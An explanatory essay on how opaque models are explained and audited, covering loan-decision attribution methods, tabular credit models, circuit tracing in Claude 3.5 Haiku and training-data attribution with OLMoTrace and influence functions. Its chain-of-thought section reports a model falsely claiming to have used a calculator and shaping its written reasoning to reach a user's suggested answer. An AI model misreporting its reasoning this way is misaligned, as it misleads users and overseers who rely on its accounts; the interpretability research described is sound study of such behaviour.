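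A yes-or-no question is in the class coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Suppose the lender claims that late payments are enough for a refusal. One applicant who has late payments and would be approved disproves the claim, and checking that counterexample takes a single run of the network. No similarly short proof is known for every "yes". With 30 yes-or-no facts, fixing one leaves about 537 million combinations of the others, and any of them might be a counterexample. "Complete" means the question is at least as hard as every other question in coNP. A method that was fast for all networks would settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

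NP is like coNP, except that the short proofs are for "yes" answers, and #P is the counting version of NP. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are thought to be harder than either NP-complete or coNP-complete ones. The third row is consistent with the quick procedure for trees described earlier, which drops one fact at a time. That procedure finds a set from which no more facts can be dropped, but a different set might be smaller.

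The smallest reason is easy to find for a points score, unlike for a tree, but the counting question is hard. Barceló and colleagues show that there is a fast way to approximate the count for a points score but, under standard assumptions, not for networks in general. Counting matters for Shapley values because, when all facts are independent and equally likely to be true or false, the average output v(S) is such a count divided by the number of possible applicants.

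These results all concern the worst case. Both networks for the loan policy are easy to check because no additional bad fact can lower their totals, so a single best-case run is enough, as it is for constrained trees. The same check works for a large network if the lender builds a monotonic constraint into it. Without such a constraint, the auditor may find a counterexample quickly or may search for a long time without knowing whether one exists.

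### Methods that disagree

People who cannot read a network usually explain its decisions after the fact, and Shapley values are only one way to do this. A gradient measures how fast the score would change if one input moved slightly. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for inputs close to the applicant's and reports that model's weights.

These methods can give conflicting results even on the scrambled network. For the refused applicant, the gradient for low income is +0.8, because a low income would push her risk score up. The Shapley value is −0.375, because her adequate income makes her less risky than the average applicant. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input and gives 0, since C is 0. Each number correctly measures something different, so a letter that called any of them "the effect of income" would not tell her what had been measured.

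*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often six explanation methods disagree. They disagreed more on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs, than on the COMPAS dataset, which has seven inputs. Disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often encountered such disagreements. One recalled a loan denial in which one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

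Krishna and colleagues also asked people how they would choose between conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A lender could therefore pick whichever method gives the most convenient reasons. Committing to a method and its settings before the first refusal would prevent this, but the method could still be wrong.

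### What an attribution cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger limit, which applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values. A method is complete if the inputs' scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

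Suppose two models score loan applicants on income alone, and both give an applicant who earns 30,000 an approval score of 0.5. Between 25,000 and 35,000, the score rises with income in one model and falls in the other. Outside that range, the models can be shaped so that each has an average score of 0.4 over all applicants. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so income gets 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 in both models. The applicant learns that her income "helped", but a small pay rise would raise her score in one model and lower it in the other.

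The theorem generalises this construction. For any two behaviours near an applicant, such as rising and falling, no test that uses only the attribution can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The theorem requires that the input be continuous (the proof extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values), that some of the comparison data lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the range of possible models be rich enough to allow the bending, as it is for ordinary neural networks. The three yes-or-no facts of the loan example fail the first condition, so the theorem does not apply to them.

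To test whether a worst-case theorem is relevant to networks trained on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They checked how well explanation methods could tell whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Shapley values were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they also failed in many cases.

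Attributions still describe linear models correctly, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. An auditor can also skip attribution and query the model directly. To find out whether another 5,000 of income would reverse a refusal, she adds it to the application and runs the model again. Broader questions need more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5 percent change in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1 percent. The test would detect such an effect with over 90 percent probability and raise no false alarms. Their calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change.

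Researchers have since looked for conditions under which explanations do carry information. In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the decision alone did not. Shapley values fail even this modest test if the model might be a decision tree of any depth, but pass once the depth has a limit. Gradients pass if there is a limit on how quickly the slope can change. Any limit will do, however large, so the guarantee can be very weak. Still, the result gives a lender something specific to disclose with an attribution, namely how complex the model can be.

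*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a notice for applicants. In its example, a model trained on German credit data refuses an applicant, and the lender advises her to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as she does not open a checking account, and that it might not hold if her job or number of dependants changes. An ordinary explanation would have left out the odd condition about the account.

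An auditor can test the claim on a card like this, because one refused applicant who met the card's conditions would disprove it. But the example uses a decision tree. For an unconstrained network, the lender would have to show that the network would refuse no applicant within the stated limits, and Barceló and colleagues found this kind of check to be hard.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a different problem, caused by retraining. When two inputs are closely correlated, equally good models can rank their importance in opposite orders. The paper proves that a ranking cannot then do all three of the following: reflect each model, stay the same across retraining and put every input in order. Its example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings, either input can rank first about half the time. The paper reports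 unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Averaging over at least 25 models makes the ranking steadier but produces ties.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that a refusal notice could depend on a random seed. Their theorem is about ranking inputs by importance to the model as a whole, so it does not directly apply to the reasons in one applicant's letter. A lender also has to explain the model it used, not one it might have trained. An audit log must therefore identify the exact trained model, because rerunning the training code may give a different explanation.

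### Rudin's argument and its price

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further, calling on people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She argued that explanations after the fact can be "misleading and often wrong" (quoted by Günther and colleagues). She reasoned that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, the lender could make decisions with the explanation and discard the black box.

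Rudin's argument works well against simplified copies of a model, such as those LIME builds. It works less well against sufficient reasons, which are exactly right about one decision and aren't meant to reproduce the rest of the model. But verifying them for a network can take so much computation that Rudin's practical point largely holds.

Her other premise is that lenders would lose little by switching, because a carefully built interpretable model usually predicts about as well as a black box on tabular data with meaningful inputs. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent test, comparing 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The most accurate was TabPFN-3, a neural network for tabular prediction with 53 million parameters. Prior Labs trained it only on synthetic tables (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). Without training it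 further, a lender enters its past loans along with the new application, and the network predicts the new loan's outcome by weighting the outcomes of past borrowers.

The comparison uses the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. TabPFN-3 averaged 0.764, and CatBoost, the best of the boosted-tree methods, averaged 0.750. Each dataset had five test portions, for a total of 70. TabPFN-3 came first on 25 of them and CatBoost on four.

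The relevant test of Rudin's premise is a comparison with logistic regression, because hundreds of boosted trees are a black box too. In a separate experiment, Baesens and colleagues removed defaults from six large datasets until defaults made up 15 percent of the loans. TabPFN-3 then scored 0.783, CatBoost 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716.

To see what these figures might mean for a lender, suppose that 10,000 people apply, 1,500 of them would default, and the lender refuses the riskiest 2,000. If the scores of defaulters and repayers both follow bell curves of the same width, the 8,000 approved loans will include roughly this many defaults:

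| Model | AUC | Defaults among 8,000 approved loans |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.783 | 720 |
| CatBoost | 0.770 | 750 |
| Logistic regression | 0.716 | 860 |

Replacing the trees with the network would avoid about 30 defaults, or 4 percent. A large lender would probably want that saving, while a small one might spend it on licences and validation. Replacing logistic regression with either black box would avoid more than 100 defaults, which few lenders would ignore.

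So the premise looks wrong for plain logistic regression, at least on these datasets. It may still hold for better interpretable models. The 33 methods do not include an explainable boosting machine, which can fit curved relationships that logistic regression misses, and the logistic regression used default settings. The gap also depends on the data. With only 750 loans, logistic regression (0.673) nearly matched CatBoost (0.677), though TabPFN-3 reached 0.700. When only one loan in 400 defaulted, logistic regression beat CatBoost, 0.689 to 0.683, and TabPFN-3 led with 0.718.

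A model that ranks borrowers well can still be wrong about how many will default. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. On 8,000 loans, that would mean about 114 more defaults than predicted. CatBoost overestimated the rate by an average of 1.27 points, and logistic regression was off by only 0.08. Baesens and colleagues consider the bias less relevant for approving loans but a serious concern for risk management, where the predicted rate itself matters. A lender can correct this bias in a separate calibration step.

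Outside lending, the lead of such networks has grown. TabArena, a general benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, ranks methods by how often they beat each other. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a version of the successor model, TabPFN-3.5, ranked first in September 2026, ahead of 88 others. It won 96 percent of its comparisons with the best method that was not a pretrained network of this type. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tests in which the model must predict later cases from earlier ones, as a lender does. Conventional networks tuned for each dataset still led on these time-ordered tests, although TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

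### What bank supervisors ask of opaque models

Bank supervisors have mostly treated the problem as a matter of model risk, the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published a revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers AI models, including those bought from outside suppliers. Under the guideline, institutions should keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one, have someone independent of the developers review it, and monitor it in use, with stricter controls for riskier models.

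An institution can do all of this with a network that nobody can read. Baesens and colleagues note that supervisors also look at how well a credit model ranks borrowers and whether its predicted default rates match the actual rates. A bank can test both using records of predictions and repayments. Such tests would reveal that TabPFN-3 underestimates default rates, but they would not show a refused applicant whether her late payments were enough for the refusal.

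Pretrained networks complicate the review because part of the model comes from a supplier and part from the bank's own data. Baesens and colleagues want separate evidence about the pretrained system, the past loans and preprocessing that the bank adds, and the resulting application. They also want a record of each version of the parameters and each method of choosing the past loans. This is essential for TabPFN-3 because the same loan application can get a different score if the bank supplies a different set of past loans. To reproduce a refusal, an auditor needs the exact table of past loans that the network used for that decision.

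## A language model's account of its own arithmetic

Unlike a credit model, a language model can write an explanation of its answer when asked. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared one such explanation with the computation that had produced the answer. They work with Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight version released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), "carried the 1" and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

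This is the method children learn at school, and the arithmetic is correct. But when the researchers traced how the model reached 95, they found a different method. One path through the network estimated the sum at around 92, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together these give 95, and neither includes a carrying step.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model's explanation differs from its actual method because it learned the two in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating training text in which people describe how they add. Its method for adding developed as training adjusted its parameters to predict the right number, by whatever internal process worked. The explanation is therefore constructed after the fact, much like the attributions in a refusal letter, even though the same network produced both the answer and the explanation.

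### Why single units are hard to read

This kind of tracing is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal computations. Claude is a transformer, a type of network that alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, for example from "36" to the equals sign, where the model has to produce the answer next. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position, using units like those in the loan network.

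Reading these units one by one doesn't get far, because a typical unit responds to many unrelated things. Researchers think this is partly due to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several of them. An invented network with two units could hold three concepts like this:

| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
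| Q | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| R | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two unit values by that concept's row and adds the results. If only P is present, the test gives 1 for P and −0.5 for Q and R, so a threshold at zero identifies P. Unit 1 changes with all three concepts, so someone who watched it alone could not say what it stood for. The arrangement works as long as few concepts occur at once. If P and Q occur together, each scores only 0.5, and if all three do, the unit values cancel out and the information is lost.

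### A replacement model and its graph

The method for separating the concepts again comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at any time. They call these units features. (In feature attribution, by contrast, a feature is an input, such as income.) In simplified notation, the transcoder works as follows:

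```
a(k) = JumpReLU( E(k) · x(k) )
ŷ(m) = D(1→m) · a(1) + D(2→m) · a(2) + … + D(m→m) · a(m)
loss = Σ ‖ŷ(m) − y(m)‖² + sparsity penalty
```

Here x(k) is the state of the original model at layer k, and a(k) lists the activation of each feature at that layer. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero if its input is below a threshold. The second line rebuilds the output of layer m from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. Training adjusts the parameters E and D to bring the rebuilt output ŷ close to the real output y, while the sparsity penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were active at each token.

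The researchers label a feature by reading passages of text in which it is active. For addition they had a better check, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot which ones activated each feature. The plots exposed mistakes in labels based on text alone. For example, the researchers had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

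To study one prompt, the researchers replace the original model's MLP layers with the features and keep the attention patterns the model computed for that prompt. At each layer they also add a correction, called an error node, for whatever the features failed to rebuild. These corrections guarantee that the result reproduces the original model's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features work the way the model does.

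The researchers then pick a single output token, here 95, and work backwards. With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight. A feature's input is the sum of these influences. The researchers draw every influence as an arrow to produce an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens of the prompt through the active features and error nodes to the output. The full graph can have millions of arrows. An algorithm removes about nine in ten of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. The researchers also group similar features by hand.

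### The two paths to 95

Simplified a great deal, the graph for 36 + 59 looks like this:

```
SIZE
"add about 57" → "about 36 plus about 60" → "sum is near 92" ──┐

├→ 95
LAST DIGIT                                                     │
"ends in 9" → "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" → "sum ends in 5" ────┘
```

The features in the middle work like entries in a memorised addition table. The network needs them because a feature's input is just one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. A single feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The four contributions that make up those two inputs also make up the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are above the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore has to recognise particular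 pairs first.

These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them by intervening in the original model. They suppressed groups of features by setting each group's activity to the negative of its usual value. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The first digit was still 9, and the last digit was 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns. Suppressing the size features disrupted the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path.

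The table-entry feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text without explicit sums. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is better evidence for the label than the original graph, because the label fits plain addition and the swap still had the effect it implied in a citation.

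### Faithful and invented reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. A chain of thought is faithful if its steps reflect the computation that led to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced one faithful example and two unfaithful ones.

In the faithful example, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that it computed the square root of 64 and used the result, as its written steps implied. The other two problems required the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot work out directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was probably guessing, but they could not rule out a computation that their method had missed.

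In the last example, the user said in the prompt that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The final step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so a cosine of 0.8 would give the user's answer. According to the graph, the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as the cosine. (The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians.) When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model's response moved away from 0.8.

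The researchers also varied the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the written reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, the model got the right answer every time, despite some second-guessing. An auditor with only black-box access could run this test and use it to disprove a claim that users' suggestions do not affect the model's reasoning.

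Tracing also shows how the suggestion entered the calculation, but not why the model used it, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. The researchers had a clear guess about what they would find, and they call the example somewhat artificial. Three examples can't show how often a model invents its reasoning, but Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier studies also found written reasoning that did not reflect the mechanisms a model used.

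### How much the method captures

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding one graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words.

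For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the MLP outputs rebuilt from the features had a normalised error of 21.7 percent. Ameisen and colleagues also ran the replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model without corrections, so errors could build up from layer to layer. Its most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80 percent confidence, so the rate on ordinary text may differ. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that nobody has adequately tested how well such replacements hold up on larger models or unfamiliar kinds of input.

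Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graph's arrows by switching off features and comparing the effect on later features with the influence the graph had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted and measured effects were in the same order. The predictions were reasonably good for features a few layers later and much worse for those many layers later.

The method's largest known gap is attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer back to a feature that was active just after "(B)" in the question. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which anyone checking the answer would want to know. The model did this through its attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining.

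### Tracing as audit evidence

An auditor needs white-box access to trace a model, which for Claude requires Anthropic's cooperation. Outsiders can use a free library, announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), to trace some models with public weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath have since discussed replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic itself. The amount of computing required is still an obstacle. Barez and colleagues cite about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, to train the transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters, and they consider the method impractical for the largest models.

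Even two auditors with access might find different features. Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are simpler relatives of transcoders and rebuild the values in a single layer. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain one from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features stay the same. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare or specialised ones vary a lot.

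The invented two-unit network shows how this can happen. Unit values of 0.5 and 0.87 could mean that P and Q are both present, or that a single fourth concept is present whose row is (0.5, 0.87). Both descriptions rebuild the values perfectly. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations determine it uniquely, so the concepts here are not identifiable from the unit values. The problem may be less severe for groups of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that retraining can change the individual features while the space they jointly cover stays much the same. An auditor should therefore record which trained transcoder she used, and ideally repeat the analysis with a second one to check whether her conclusion holds.

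Whole mechanisms can be ambiguous too. Barez and colleagues describe a dispute over how small networks learn a task from abstract algebra. One team proposed an explanation in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third found gaps in both in 2025. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two causes of ambiguity. In underspecification, there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. In overdetermination, the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, so more evidence of the same kind won't single one out. Parallel pathways are common in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it reached "Austin" partly by way of "Texas" and partly through direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin".

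*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* raises the more basic worry that some methods find explanations where there is nothing to explain. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and got apparently significant brain activity, because they had not corrected for the large number of tests they ran. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with all its parameters set at random. Some of the network's internal values still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on those values had some success at telling positive reviews from negative ones. This is possible because a random network, although it has learned nothing, still passes on information about the words it receives.

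The paper acknowledges that a standard correction would probably remove the correlations in this example. But it also collects reports of plausible findings in random networks from several other methods, including sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits (groups of connected components that carry out a task). It recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network, and trusting a result only if it clearly exceeds what the copy produces. For classifiers like the one in the BERT example, this test removed some false findings and made others look much weaker. A randomised copy of Claude could not add, so there would be no correct 95 to trace, but the comparison could still show how many features with neat arithmetical labels appear in a network that can't do arithmetic.

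Each graph is also limited to one output token for one prompt. The graph for 95 does not cover 37 + 58, which also equals 95. It does not cover the words "carried the 1" either, because Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer and not the explanation that followed it. We therefore know more about how the model added than about why it described the addition as it did. For two-digit sums, the researchers were able to study how the features connect across all 10,000 cases, but nobody can list every case for a task such as writing refusal letters.

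Interventions answer some of these objections. Even if other descriptions fit the network equally well, researchers can suppress a group of features in the original model and see whether the answer changes. This is enough to confirm narrow claims. The table below applies the three verdicts from Zhao's work on auditable claims to the 36 + 59 case.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing either last-digit feature group changes the last digit of the answer but not the first | The answers were 98 and 91 | Supported |
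| Suppressing one last digit makes the model add the other one to itself | 98 fits (9 + 9 = 18), but 91 does not (6 + 6 = 12) | Contradicted |
| The model did no carrying when it computed 95 | The graph leaves out part of the computation | Undecidable |

These claims only illustrate the form, because whoever wrote them already knew the answers. In a real audit, the auditor would have to name the features, the layers and the strength of the suppression beforehand. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which is reasonable when exploring a model but not when auditing one.

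Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what role it plays. They also note that other parts of a network can compensate for a suppressed component, so suppressing an important component may have only a small effect. In the addition case, the answer of 98 does not rule out the school method, because 9 + 9 also produces a one to carry. The better evidence against carrying is that suppressing the last-digit features left the size estimate mostly intact.

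A more decisive test would replace "ends in 9" with "ends in 0" and leave the size features unchanged. Under the school method, 6 + 0 leaves nothing to carry, so the answer should fall to 86. If a separate path sets the size, the answer should stay in the nineties, at 96.

Claims that something is absent are the hardest to support, because a mechanism missing from the replacement model may still exist in the original. Barez and colleagues want an auditor who looks for signs of deception and finds none to state how much she examined, for instance only the nodes and arrows with the top 10 percent of attribution scores. Lindsey and colleagues think their own method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing should make people only slightly less worried that a model is dangerous.

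## Tracing a language model's answer to its training text

Circuit tracing showed part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 95, but not which training text it learned addition from. Outsiders can rarely investigate this, because most developers keep their training data secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the full training data of its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches this data for word-for-word matches with an OLMo answer. For the largest model it supports, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

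### From an answer to a ranked list of documents

OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch cannot continue past the end of a sentence or line, and it doesn't count if it lies inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. For each one, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and it keeps those with the lowest products. Long stretches and rare words both lower the product. The number kept is 5 percent of the answer's length, or 23 stretches for an answer of 458 tokens.
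3. It retrieves up to ten extracts that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches into one highlight, and extracts from the same document into one entry.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search score that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The search query is the user's prompt plus the whole answer, so a document on the same subject usually ranks above one that shares only a phrase.

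Most of the work is in finding the matches. An answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible stretches, and comparing each of them with 4.6 trillion tokens would take far too long. The tool avoids this with an index prepared in advance, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. If the entire training text were "the needle was built for the fair", the index would look like this:

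```
built for the fair
fair
for the fair
needle was built for the fair
the fair
the needle was built for the fair
was built for the fair
```

Suppose the model writes "the tower was built for the queen". To find the longest match starting at "was", the tool looks up where "was built for the queen" would go in the list. It belongs just after the last line, which starts with the same four words. Sorting puts lines with the same beginning next to each other, so the tool can find the longest match with one lookup and a comparison with the neighbouring lines. The longest match starting at "built" is "built for the", which the tool discards because it lies inside "was built for the".

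Each comparison in a lookup halves the part of the list left to search, so 4.6 trillion lines need only about 42 comparisons. The tool also runs the lookups for all starting words in parallel. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and retrieving the extracts took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer. The test ran on a single machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no specialised AI chips.

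### What a match shows

In one example, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool highlighted these words and displayed training documents that contained them. For most such documents, a user can also find the address of the original web page and judge how reliable the page is.

The match shows that these words occur in the training data, and anyone with the index can repeat the search. It doesn't show that the date is right, because the tool would also highlight a wrong date if a web page in the data contained it. Nor does it show where OLMo got the date. OLMo might have learned it from pages that word it differently, which the tool cannot match. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as having a causal effect on the answer, or as citations for it.

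Arithmetic shows more clearly that a match in the training data may not be the cause of an answer. The sum 36 + 59 = 95 very likely appears in Claude's training data, but the circuit tracing found that the model worked out the answer along two paths. When OLMo solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, OLMoTrace found the whole calculation, including the result, 210, in the training data. That match is consistent with OLMo either recalling the calculation or working it out.

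A missing highlight is also weak evidence that the words are absent from the training data, because the second step discards most matches.

The documents are usually on a subject related to the answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated their relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the top-ranked document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. A human expert who rated results from an earlier version gave the top document 1.90, compared with GPT-4o's 1.73. These scores measure whether a document shares the answer's subject, not whether it influenced the answer.

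### Estimating cause with influence functions

Training-data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a model's output. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Testing every document this way would take 3.2 billion retrainings for OLMo. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

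```
I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(θ*, z)

estimated rise in L(θ*, z′) if z is removed = I(z, z′) / n
```

Here z is a training example, z′ is the output under study, n is the number of training examples and θ* is the list of trained parameters. L is the loss, which is high when a language model gives a text a low probability. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss changes as each parameter changes, so the gradient for z shows how that example influenced the parameters. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse converts that gradient into a movement of the parameters, which is smaller where the loss curves steeply. The gradient for z′ then converts this movement into a change in the loss on the output. A positive result means that removing z would make the output less likely.

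We can check the formula by hand on a model with one parameter. Suppose the model always predicts the same number θ, its loss is the squared error, and it learns from 100 numbers with a mean of 5. Training sets θ to 5. We want to estimate how removing a training example of 9 would change the loss on a new case of 8. The gradients are 2 × (5 − 8) = −6 for the new case and 2 × (5 − 9) = −8 for the training example, and the curvature is 2. The formula therefore predicts that the loss will rise by (−6) × ½ × (−8) / 100 = 0.24. If we remove the 9 and retrain, θ falls to 4.96 and the loss on the new case rises from 9 to 9.244, an increase of 0.244, which is very close to the estimate.

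The formula works so well in this example because the loss is a perfect bowl and training ended at the bottom, as the derivation assumes. But developers rarely train a large network until the loss has settled, and the loss is often flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. In a flat direction the curvature is zero, so H has no inverse. The usual fixes make H invertible, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the formula then no longer estimates the effect of removing an example. H is also too big to compute. For a model with 100 million parameters, which is small by current standards, it has 10^16 entries.

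Removing one training example may not be the right experiment. The result depends heavily on chance differences between training runs. Also, if fifty web pages give the date of the Space Needle, removing any one of them would probably change nothing, even if OLMo learned the date from all fifty together.

Another family of methods follows the training run step by step, so it doesn't need to assume that training minimized the model's error. But *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that these methods assumed a simpler training procedure than the one developers now use. The paper compared the methods' estimates with the measured effect of leaving an example out of one training step. With the smallest training steps, correcting the mismatch raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, an older language model, and from 0.33 to 0.67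 for a Llama model with a billion parameters. With the largest steps tested on the Llama model, the corrected estimates reached only 0.28. These methods also require the developer to log, during training, which examples are used at each step.

### Removing the data and retraining

Earlier evaluations of language models often could not identify which training examples had mattered. To address this, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself", and trained one model on all the sentences and another on only those without the property. Both models then scored pairs of test sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If the first model gave the correct sentence a higher probability and the second did not, the removed sentences were the likely source of the difference.

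For these pairs, they tested whether they could use influence scores to find the relevant sentences in a sample of about five million. They subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one, then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property. The GPT-2-type models were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

The experiment compared three ways of handling the curvature. GradSim ignores it, and TrackStar estimates it from how the gradients of different examples vary together. K-FAC, in theory the most faithful of the three, approximates it layer by layer. The baseline was BM25, the keyword score that OLMoTrace uses for ranking. The table gives the results for the largest models.

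| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Share of top ten with the property (best influence method) | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% | lower |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% | about equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% | lower |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
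| Facts, model trained on openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | lower |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy on the four grammatical properties and almost zero on the facts. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was the weakest.

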